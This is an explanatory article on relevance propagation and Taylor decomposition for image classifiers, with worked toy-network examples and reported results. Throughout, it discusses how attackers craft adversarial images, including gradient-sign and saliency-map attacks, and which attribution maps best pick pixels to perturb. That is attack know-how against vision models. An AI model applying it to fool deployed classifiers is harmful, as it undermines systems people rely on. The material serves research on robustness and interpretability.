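# Relevance Propagation and Taylor Decomposition: Finding the Pixels That Decide an Image Classification, and Attacking Them

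## Image classifiers, pixel scores and adversarial images

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Taylor decomposition are methods for explaining what an image classifier does with a particular picture. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "scooter" or "panda", by giving every class a score. Both methods divide the score of one class among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel counts in favour of the class and negative if it counts against it. People use a map of these relevances to check whether a classifier responds to the object in the picture or to something beside it.

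Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that the network misclassifies them. An attacker who wants to alter as few pixels as possible could also use a relevance map to choose them. How well this works depends on what the map's scores measure.

### From pixels to a class score

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. The numbers pass through layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice for this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Neuron j then computes

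x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j),

where the x_i are the outputs of the layer below, the w_ij are the weights and b_j is the bias. Training sets the weights and biases. Explaining or attacking a prediction comes afterwards and leaves them untouched.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. A function with the name softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

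p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

The probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of the predicted class is the network's confidence. Methods that divide a prediction among pixels usually work on the logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, follows this convention. An attacker can remove the label "panda" by lowering the panda logit or by raising another animal's logit above it, but a relevance map for the panda logit covers only the first method.

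A network with three pixels and two hidden neurons is small enough to compute by hand. Its pixels range from −2 to 2. (Negative values are normal in practice, since engineers usually subtract an average brightness before they feed an image to a network.) There are no biases, and the image is x = (1, 2, 1). The forward pass, from pixels to score, runs as follows:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = ReLU(2 + 2 − 1) = 3

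h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = ReLU(−1 + 2 + 1) = 2

f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 6 − 2 = 4

There are two classes, A and B. The score f is the logit of class A, and the logit of class B stays at zero, so the classifier picks A when f is positive and B when f is negative. Softmax then gives class A a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is 98.2% at f = 4. Confidence changes slowly when the score is this high. Halving the score to 2 lowers confidence only to 88.1%, and at f = 0 it is 50% and the classes are tied.

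The gradient of f has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which f changes as that pixel rises and the others stay fixed. Here the chain rule gives each entry by multiplying the weights along each route from the pixel to f and adding the products. The first pixel acts on h₁ with weight 2 and on h₂ with weight −1, and h₁ and h₂ act on f with weights 2 and −1, so the first entry is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5. The second is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, and the third is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. The gradient is therefore (5, 1, −3), and raising the first pixel from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from 4 to 4.5.

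These slopes hold only while both hidden neurons stay active. If a change in the pixels pushes a ReLU's input below zero, the paths through that neuron stop contributing to the gradient, which jumps to new values. In a large network, backpropagation does the same calculation for all pixels in a single backward pass, so anyone who has the weights can find the gradient with little computation.

### Contribution and sensitivity

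A pixel's contribution is the part of the score that comes from that pixel. Its sensitivity is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. The two are easy to confuse because both give one number per pixel and can be shown as a heatmap.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a linear classifier to distinguish a pixel's contribution to the score from the score's sensitivity to that pixel. The classifier's score is a weighted sum, f = Σ_p x_p w_p. The natural contribution of pixel p is its term, x_p w_p, and the contributions add up to f. Sensitivity depends only on the weight, and common variants discard its sign by reporting |w_p| or w_p². A pixel with a large weight and a value of zero therefore has high sensitivity but no contribution, because changing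 its value would change the score substantially but its current value adds nothing.

The same authors show the difference on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity is high on stretches of empty street, because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score. LRP, which aims to measure what each pixel contributes to the score, marks the parts of the scooter itself. The street is irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the network classified the image as a scooter. But an empty patch of road could be a good target for an attacker if a small change there moves the score a long way.

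In the three-pixel network, the gradient alone cannot explain the score of 4, because the image (1, 1, 1) has the same gradient, (5, 1, −3), but a score of 3.

In a linear classifier without a bias, each pixel's contribution to the score is undisputed. In a network with ReLUs, pixels affect the score jointly, so dividing the score among them requires a rule for sharing out joint effects. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues that applied six methods to the same predictions on four tasks and found a median rank correlation between two explanations of below 0.5. Unlike the gradient, which depends only on the network and the image, a pixel's contribution also depends on the method used to compute it.

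### Adversarial examples

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered and named such images for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign x + r to l while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs that the network had classified correctly, it labelled every altered version "ostrich".

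Adversarial changes fool a network because of their direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The search for "ostrich" is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier. With two classes, as in the three-pixel network, there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

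Every attack needs a limit, called the perturbation budget, because an attacker who may repaint the whole image can obtain any label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual ways of measuring this budget. The table applies them to a greyscale MNIST image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Budget | What it measures | One pixel goes from black to white | Every pixel changes by 0.1 |
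|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels that change | 1 | 784 |
| L2 | Total size: the square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 2.8 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | Largest change to any single pixel | 1 | 0.1 |

An L0 budget of 10 allows large changes to ten pixels but not a faint change across the whole picture. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a faint change to every pixel but no large change to any of them. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three distance measures matches human perception perfectly. In colour images, they count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes.

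How useful a pixel ranking is to an attacker depends largely on how the perturbation is limited. An L0 limit restricts the number of pixels the attacker can change, so the main problem is choosing which ones. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel and only has to decide whether to raise or lower each one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used that observation to build a very fast attack. Suppose a classifier is linear and every value in the image may change by at most ε. The most damaging change moves each value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of values even though no value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average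 magnitude of 0.01 and each value moves by 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image, the score moves by about 24, although no individual change is conspicuous.

Deep networks are not linear, but ReLU networks are linear in pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is linear enough. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient of the training loss J, a quantity that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability:

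x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J).

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. High confidence therefore does not show that an image is unaltered. People can still read the altered digits easily.

### What the attacker knows

Gradients and relevance maps both require the network's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings, but may be able to submit images and see the network's answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Many researchers, including Carlini and Wagner, use "white-box"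 more loosely for an attacker who has the architecture and the weights.

A black-box attacker, who lacks the target network's weights, can train a surrogate model and compute the attack on that, hoping it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training networks on two separate halves of the MNIST training set, and found that attacks transfer but need larger changes to the image. Adversarial images made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other to only 5.9%. Enlarging the changes by about 40% on average raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

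Knowledge of the defence also matters. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. A defence that stops old attacks may therefore still fail against new ones.

Adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data, is the defence that has lasted. It makes classifiers more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 classifiers trained this way. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Its accuracy drops to 75.28% under a standard set of attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, a much harder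 set with 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong robust model's accuracy falls from 79.7% to 62.3% at a budget of 4/255. In both cases, the attacks still make the network misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right.

### How the two lines of work met

Research on adversarial examples and research on explaining predictions developed in parallel, and they are related because the pixels that decide a classification are also the ones an attacker can target. In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues already pointed to earlier work on explaining individual classifications, which they thought could identify the parts of an image behind a correct label. In July 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced pixel-wise decomposition by LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for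 Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, as a tool for human experts who want to verify a classifier's decision.

Four months later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used such a list in an attack. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* describes an adversarial saliency map, which scores each pixel by how well changing it serves the attacker's goal. They altered the pixels that scored highest. On MNIST, they made the network classify a digit as another digit of their choice in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. They computed the map from the network's derivatives, so it ranked pixels by sensitivity. The paper left open whether a map of contributions, which LRP had just made available, would have picked better or worse targets.

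## Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP works backwards through a network. It starts with the score of one class, divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints on this division. Several rules for dividing the score meet the constraints, at least approximately, and they can produce quite different relevance maps for the same image.

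### Conservation and messages

The central constraint is conservation. The relevances in every layer must add up to the same total, which is the class score:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p.

Here j runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer below, and p over the pixels. Bach and colleagues secure conservation one neuron at a time. Each neuron j passes part of its relevance to every neuron i that feeds into it. They call this part a message and write it R_i←j. The messages that leave a neuron must add up to its relevance, and the messages that reach a neuron make up its relevance:

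Σ_i R_i←j = R_j and R_i = Σ_j R_i←j.

A relevance map can satisfy conservation and still be meaningless. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier, dividing its score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute value of each pixel's term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so every pixel seems to support the prediction.

The three-pixel network has the same problem. While both hidden neurons are active, it computes f = 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃, and at the image (1, 2, 1) the terms are 5, 2 and −3. Dividing the score of 4 in the ratio of their absolute values, 5 : 2 : 3, gives (2, 0.8, 1.2). The third pixel receives positive relevance although it lowers the score. An attacker who believed this map and set the third pixel to zero would raise the score from 4 to 7.

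### The basic rule

For a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues prefer to give each pixel its own signed term. The basic rule carries this idea over to a network. If neuron i has the output x_i and the connection to neuron j has the weight w_ij, then i contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij to j. The total input of j is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, and each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

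R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

In the three-pixel network, the output has a relevance of 4. The hidden neuron h₁ contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to it and h₂ contributes −1 × 2 = −2, so h₁ receives (6/4) × 4 = 6 and h₂ receives (−2/4) × 4 = −2. The pixels contribute 2, 2 and −1 to h₁, a total of 3, so h₁ splits its 6 into 4, 4 and −2. They contribute −1, 2 and 1 to h₂, a total of 2, so h₂ splits its −2 into 1, −2 and −1. Adding up the messages at each pixel gives

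R = (4 + 1, 4 − 2, −2 − 1) = (5, 2, −3),

with a sum of 4. The first pixel gets a positive message from h₂ even though it contributes negatively to that neuron. This is because h₂ counts against class A, and the first pixel keeps h₂ low.

Biases absorb some of the relevance. With a bias b_j, the messages from neuron j add up to R_j(1 − b_j/z_j). If h₁ had a bias of 1, the score would be 6, but the pixels would still receive (5, 2, −3) and the bias would absorb the other 2. Users who want exact conservation can spread the bias's share over the neuron's inputs.

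### When contributions nearly cancel

The basic rule divides by z_j, which can be tiny even when the individual contributions are large. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.99 to a neuron. The total is 0.01, so one input receives 1,000 times the neuron's relevance and the other −999 times. The two messages still sum to the neuron's relevance, but values this large can dominate the map.

Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j so that the denominator moves away from zero:

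R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j.

With ε = 1, the factors of 1,000 and −999 shrink to about 9.9 and −9.9. However, a neuron without a bias passes on only the fraction |z_j|/(|z_j| + ε) of its relevance. In the three-pixel network with ε = 1, the output passes on 4/5 of its relevance, h₁ 3/4 and h₂ 2/3. The pixels receive about (2.93, 1.33, −1.73), which adds up to 2.53 instead of 4.

The loss is greatest at neurons with small totals, so a large ε also changes the pixels' relative shares. Some users want this effect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sets ε to 0.1 and notes that this relatively large value damps neurons with small totals and spreads the relevance more smoothly.

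The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α + β = 1.

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, so z_j⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to j and z_j⁻ the sum of all negative ones. Nothing cancels within either sum, so each fraction lies between 0 and 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, a neuron with relevance R passes 2R to the inputs that raise it and −R to the inputs that lower it, however weak the opposing inputs are. The rule conserves relevance as long as the neuron has inputs of both kinds and no bias.

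In the three-pixel network, the output now passes 8 to h₁ and −4 to h₂. The first two pixels receive 8 each from h₁, and the third receives −8. The pixels receive 4, −5.33 and −2.67 from h₂. Their totals are about (12, 2.67, −10.67), which sum to 4. Samek and colleagues write the rule with a minus sign before β, so their paper and most later work give the same setting as α = 2, β = 1.

| Way of dividing the score of 4 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
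|---|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute size of the terms | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Basic rule | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 2.93 | 1.33 | −1.73 | 2.53 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 12 | 2.67 | −10.67 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = β = 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 4 |

The last row uses a setting that Bach and colleagues use to illustrate conservation. It satisfies the constraint but makes every pixel's relevance positive again, because a positive β assigns positive relevance to inputs that lower a neuron's activation. A usable map therefore needs β to be zero or negative in their notation.

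With α = 2, the relevances also grow. Their absolute values add up to 25.3 in the table, compared with 10 under the basic rule. A neuron with relevance R passes on 2R and −R, so each layer can triple the total absolute relevance. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 worked well on the CaffeNet network but that α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The growth in relevance may explain this difference. Setting α = 1 and β = 0, also known as the z⁺ rule, passes relevance only along positive contributions, which gives (2, 2, 0) in the example. This rule follows from a Taylor expansion of each neuron.

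### The basic rule is gradient × input

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) points out that LRP, unlike the backpropagation used in training, does not use gradients. But in a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient × input. The gradient of the three-pixel network is (5, 1, −3), and multiplying it by the image (1, 2, 1) gives (5, 2, −3).

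Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved the equivalence in *Not Just a Black Box* by showing that the denominators cancel from layer to layer. The claim is that R_j = x_j g_j in every layer, where g_j is the gradient of f with respect to the output x_j of neuron j.

1. The score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, f = Σ_j x_j w_j. The output's relevance is f, so neuron j receives (x_j w_j / f) · f = x_j w_j. Since w_j is the gradient g_j, the claim holds for this layer.
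2. Suppose it holds for some layer. If neuron j is active, its output equals its total input, x_j = z_j. The message to input i is then (x_i w_ij / z_j) · z_j g_j = x_i w_ij g_j.
3. If neuron j is inactive, its output and its relevance are zero, so it passes nothing on. The gradient through it is zero as well.
4. Adding the messages gives R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij g_j, where the sum covers the active neurons. By the chain rule, this sum is the gradient of f with respect to x_i, so the claim also holds one layer further down.

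Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, gave a similar proof that includes max pooling. They treat each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1. The pixels still receive gradient × input, but the biases receive part of the score.

When a ReLU network uses the basic rule throughout, the cancellation makes a neuron's relevance shrink along with its total z, so small denominators do little harm. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes this in terms of the activation function g. LRP uses the ratio g(z)/z where backpropagation uses the derivative. For an active ReLU, both are 1. A sigmoid neuron, which squeezes its total into the range from 0 to 1, outputs about 0.5 at z = 0.01, so the ratio is about 50. On networks with sigmoid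 neurons, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps and concentrated relevance on a few pixels.

Ancona and colleagues and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) both state the equivalence for the epsilon rule. Shrikumar and colleagues make clear that the equivalence is exact only as ε goes to zero, and the table shows how much a large ε can change the result.

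An attacker who has the gradient can compute a basic LRP map with one multiplication per pixel. If LRP finds better pixels to attack than gradient × input does in a ReLU network, the improvement must come from one of the other LRP rules.

Multiplying by the input changes what the map measures. Gradient × input estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate is exact in the three-pixel network, where setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 5, from 4 to −1. But, as in a linear classifier, a pixel whose value is already zero receives no relevance. This includes black pixels in MNIST digits and pixels of average brightness in mean-subtracted photographs.

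Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The basic LRP rule placed almost all relevance on the digit itself. The gradient also marked the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9. An attacker adding ink would look for such a gap, but the basic LRP map leaves it blank. The basic rule's maps were crisp on clean images but deteriorated when the researchers added noise, partly because the background pixels were no longer zero.

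### Different rules for different layers

Most image classifiers since 2012 have been convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch. Dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, usually come last. Practitioners often apply a different LRP rule to each type of layer and call the combination a composite.

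*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended in 2020. It uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers to combine the strengths of the two rules and limit their weaknesses. A variant adds a flat rule in the lowest layer, where each neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs.

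Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) introduced Zennit in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*. Zennit is a program that applies such composites to networks written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. They think the biggest challenge in using methods like LRP is assigning the right rule to every layer. The table lists four ready-made composites from Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, for a network whose first layer is convolutional.

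| Composite | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | z⁺ | z⁺ | epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | alpha-beta | alpha-beta | epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | flat | z⁺ | epsilon |
| EpsilonGammaBox | box | gamma | epsilon |

The gamma rule increases positive weights, by 25% at Zennit's setting of γ = 0.25, and then works like the basic rule. The box rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. Anders and colleagues call EpsilonGammaBox the best-practice set of rules.

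The choice of rules changes the relevances even in a tiny network. Applying the basic rule between the output and the hidden neurons of the three-pixel network, and the z⁺ rule between the hidden neurons and the pixels, gives pixel relevances of (3, 1.67, −0.67). The third pixel's relevance changes from −3 to −0.67 although the network and the image are the same. A published LRP map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

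*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that composites work well in image networks and mentions a simpler default, the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer. This rule has no settings to tune, but it produces only positive relevances, so the map cannot show evidence against a class. *EVO-LRP* (2025) instead tunes the rules' settings by evolutionary search, with separate searches for qualities such as faithfulness and sparseness. The resulting maps look sharper, but they depend on which quality the user chooses to optimize.

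### Pooling and normalisation layers

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small regions. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each region, and LRP passes all the relevance to the neuron that supplied it. Average pooling takes the mean. For average pooling, Zennit divides the relevance in proportion to each neuron's value, while Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, divide it equally. They say GoogLeNet's maps are blurrier than those of the network VGG16 because of GoogLeNet's average pooling layers.

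Batch normalisation rescales and shifts a layer's outputs using constants that are fixed after training. Zennit temporarily merges these constants into the weights and bias of the neighbouring layer before applying any rule. This matters because some LRP rules give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

The difference can be large. Without its ReLUs, the three-pixel network still gives f = 4 for the image (1, 2, 1), and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 still gives (12, 2.67, −10.67). But the two layers are then equivalent to the single layer 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃, for which the same rule gives (5.71, 2.29, −4). The basic rule gives (5, 2, −3) for both the two-layer and single-layer versions.

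Older networks often use local renormalisation, which divides a neuron's output by a quantity that depends on its neighbours. Bach and colleagues suggest approximating such a layer with a Taylor expansion, while Gu and colleagues pass relevance through normalisation layers unchanged. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a summary by the Fraunhofer HHI group that co-developed the method, LRP now also covers recurrent networks and some clustering methods. Attention layers, the main component of newer image models, need their own propagation rules.

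### Where to start, and what it costs

LRP can start from a class's probability instead of its logit, but a probability close to 1 barely changes with further evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs that feed a sigmoid. If the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the output. If both are 100, each contributes only 0.25, although the first input has not changed. The first input contributes 100 to the value before the sigmoid in both cases.

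Software may also start from a fixed value. The example code of Anders and colleagues gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all others 0. Every rule in this section multiplies the incoming relevance by factors that do not depend on that relevance, so starting from a fixed value only rescales the map. In the three-pixel network, the basic rule would give (1.25, 0.5, −0.75). But if the logit is negative, starting from 1 also reverses the sign of every relevance, and a user who overlooks this will mistake evidence for the class for evidence against it, and vice versa.

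*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows how to implement a propagation rule with existing deep learning functions. For each layer, the program runs a forward pass with weights modified to suit the rule to get the denominators, divides the relevances by them, calls the gradient function to send the quotients back through the weights, and multiplies the result by the layer's inputs. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass.

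Methods that cover up parts of the image and observe the score need at least one forward pass for each part they test, or 50,176 passes to test every pixel of a 224 × 224 image separately. Ancona and colleagues mention cases where this took hours for one image. LRP's speed also depends on the code. In 2018, Gu and colleagues measured 30 seconds per map for VGG16 with the original authors' program, which ran only on CPUs. Their own GPU version took 0.18 seconds, fast enough for an attacker to recompute the map after every change to an image.

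### Separating one class from its rivals

A relevance map for one logit can highlight pixels that support several classes. Such pixels may do little to decide the label, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting each neuron's average weight over all classes from its weights into the last layer. A neuron that raises all logits equally then contributes zero.

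Gu and colleagues encountered the problem in photographs containing both zebras and elephants. LRP highlighted both animals, whichever of the two classes they used it to explain. They used the z⁺ rule in all layers above the first, so the result may not apply to the basic rule or to composites.

Their solution, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for everything that is not the target class and subtracts it:

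R_contrastive = max(0, R_target − R_rest).

They offer two ways to compute the second map. One spreads the target's logit evenly over all other classes and propagates it from there. The other starts from the target again but reverses the signs of the weights into its output, so the z⁺ rule follows the evidence against the class. Both versions isolated the zebras for the class "zebra" and the elephants for "African elephant". *EVO-LRP* similarly subtracts a map for all classes together from the map for one class.

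Gu and colleagues also tested whether the contrastive maps identify pixels that affect the network's output more. In each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the most relevant pixel with average values and measured how much the activation of the correct class fell.

| Method that chose the patch | Average drop, AlexNet | Average drop, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.077 | 0.081 |
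| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, evenly spread | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP clearly improved on LRP in AlexNet, the smaller and older network, but only slightly in VGG16. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU, found the most damaging patches in VGG16. The plain gradient did slightly better than LRP on both networks. These results give an attacker who can use only one patch no reason to prefer LRP with the z⁺ rule to the gradient.

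Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected to the even spread. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an elephant standing next to the zebra receives only 1/999 of the penalty, the same as a class that is nowhere in the picture. Their method, SGLRP, weights each rival by its probability. It starts from the gradient of the target's probability p_t with respect to each logit:

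R_t = p_t(1 − p_t) for the target class t, and R_k = −p_t p_k for every other class k.

Suppose a network with three classes gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.3 and "submarine" 0.1. To explain "zebra", SGLRP starts with 0.24 at the zebra output, −0.18 at the elephant output and −0.06 at the submarine output. These values add up to zero because the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t. Contrastive LRP with an even spread also starts from a total of zero, but it gives the elephant and submarine outputs the same negative value. When the network is very confident, SGLRP's starting values become tiny (about 0.001 for the target at a confidence of 99.9%), so the map needs rescaling to be readable.

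Iwana and colleagues tested SGLRP on VGG16 by masking square patches between 1 and 9 pixels wide. At every size, masking SGLRP's most relevant point lowered the probability of the correct class more than masking the point chosen by LRP or contrastive LRP. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from a late layer, did slightly better than SGLRP for patches at least 5 pixels wide.

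The researchers then made maps for the class with the second-highest probability, which often belongs to another object in the picture. SGLRP now did best at every size. Masking the most relevant point in LRP's map made the second class more likely, as did masking a random point. LRP's point therefore probably lay on the main object, even though the map was supposed to explain the second class. SGLRP did poorly when the target object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

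An attacker can also flip a label by raising another class's logit, so starting values that include the other classes suit an attack better than a single logit. But contrastive LRP and SGLRP both end by setting negative relevances to zero, which removes the pixels that support other classes. An attacker who wants to strengthen those pixels needs the map from before this step.

In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) chose SGLRP to attack object detectors, programs that locate objects in pictures, because it excludes irrelevant regions well. Detectors report many objects at once, so the researchers adapted the starting values to cover several outputs in a single map.

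## Taylor decomposition, for the whole network and for each neuron

Many rules satisfy the constraints that define LRP. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe the choice among them as mainly heuristic. Taylor decomposition instead starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value at that point plus the gradient there times the distance from it. Montavon and colleagues trace this way of dividing up a prediction to econometrics, where Bazen and Joutard used it to extend Oaxaca's method for analysing wage differences between men and women.

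### Expanding the classifier around a root point

Suppose that a classifier's score f is positive when it detects a class and negative when it does not. Bach and colleagues expand f around an image x̃ with a score of exactly zero, where the classifier is as uncertain as it can be. Such an image is a root point. Since f(x̃) = 0, only the gradient terms and a remainder are left:

f(x) = Σ_p R_p + ε, with R_p = (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p).

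The relevance of pixel p is the score's gradient with respect to p at the root, times the difference between p's value in the image and its value in the root. A pixel therefore receives relevance only if its value differs from the root and the score at the root is sensitive to it. The remainder ε contains the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues leave these out of the map because most of them involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among those pixels.

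Bach and colleagues illustrate a good root with a photograph of a building. The ideal root is the same photograph with the building blurred. The two images then differ only in the building, so the trees and sky around it receive no relevance. In practice this image isn't available, but the formula works with any root. Bach and colleagues ask for one close to x, which keeps the remainder small, and suggest averaging over several roots.

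### Blank images, other digits and the nearest root

Bach and colleagues tried different roots on MNIST, with a network that classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. For two handwritten 7s, they used a blank image as the root. The maps assigned positive relevance to the upper part of each digit, most of all to the horizontal bar. They also used a blank image to explain the class 3 score of handwritten 5s. Strokes that a 5 shares with a 3 received positive relevance, while the vertical stroke at the upper left, which a 3 usually lacks, received negative relevance.

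For each handwritten 2, the most similar 6 served as the root. The map assigned relevance to the upper arc and the tail of the 2, but also to an empty area on the left, where the 6 has its long arc. With a blank image as the root, this area would have received no relevance, because the 2 and the blank image are identical there. Missing ink can therefore count as evidence only if the root has ink in the same place.

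To find a root between two classes, a program can search the straight line from x to an image x′ whose score has the opposite sign. A continuous score must pass through zero somewhere on that line. Bach and colleagues warn that this works badly for photographs. Even the closest photograph of another class is usually very different from x, so the points between them are unrealistic blends and give poor maps.

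The three-pixel network shows how much the Taylor decomposition depends on the root. The network gives the image (1, 2, 1) a score of 4, and it computes f = 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ while both hidden neurons are active. The image (0, 2, 1) scores −1 and belongs to class B.

| Root point | How to find it | Distance (L2) | Relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Blank image | 2.45 | (5, 2, −3) | 4 |
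| (0.2, 2, 1) | On the line to (0, 2, 1) | 0.80 | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| (1, −1, 1) | Lower only the second pixel | 3.00 | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |
| (0.43, 1.89, 1.34) | Nearest root | 0.68 | (2.86, 0.11, 1.03) | 4 |

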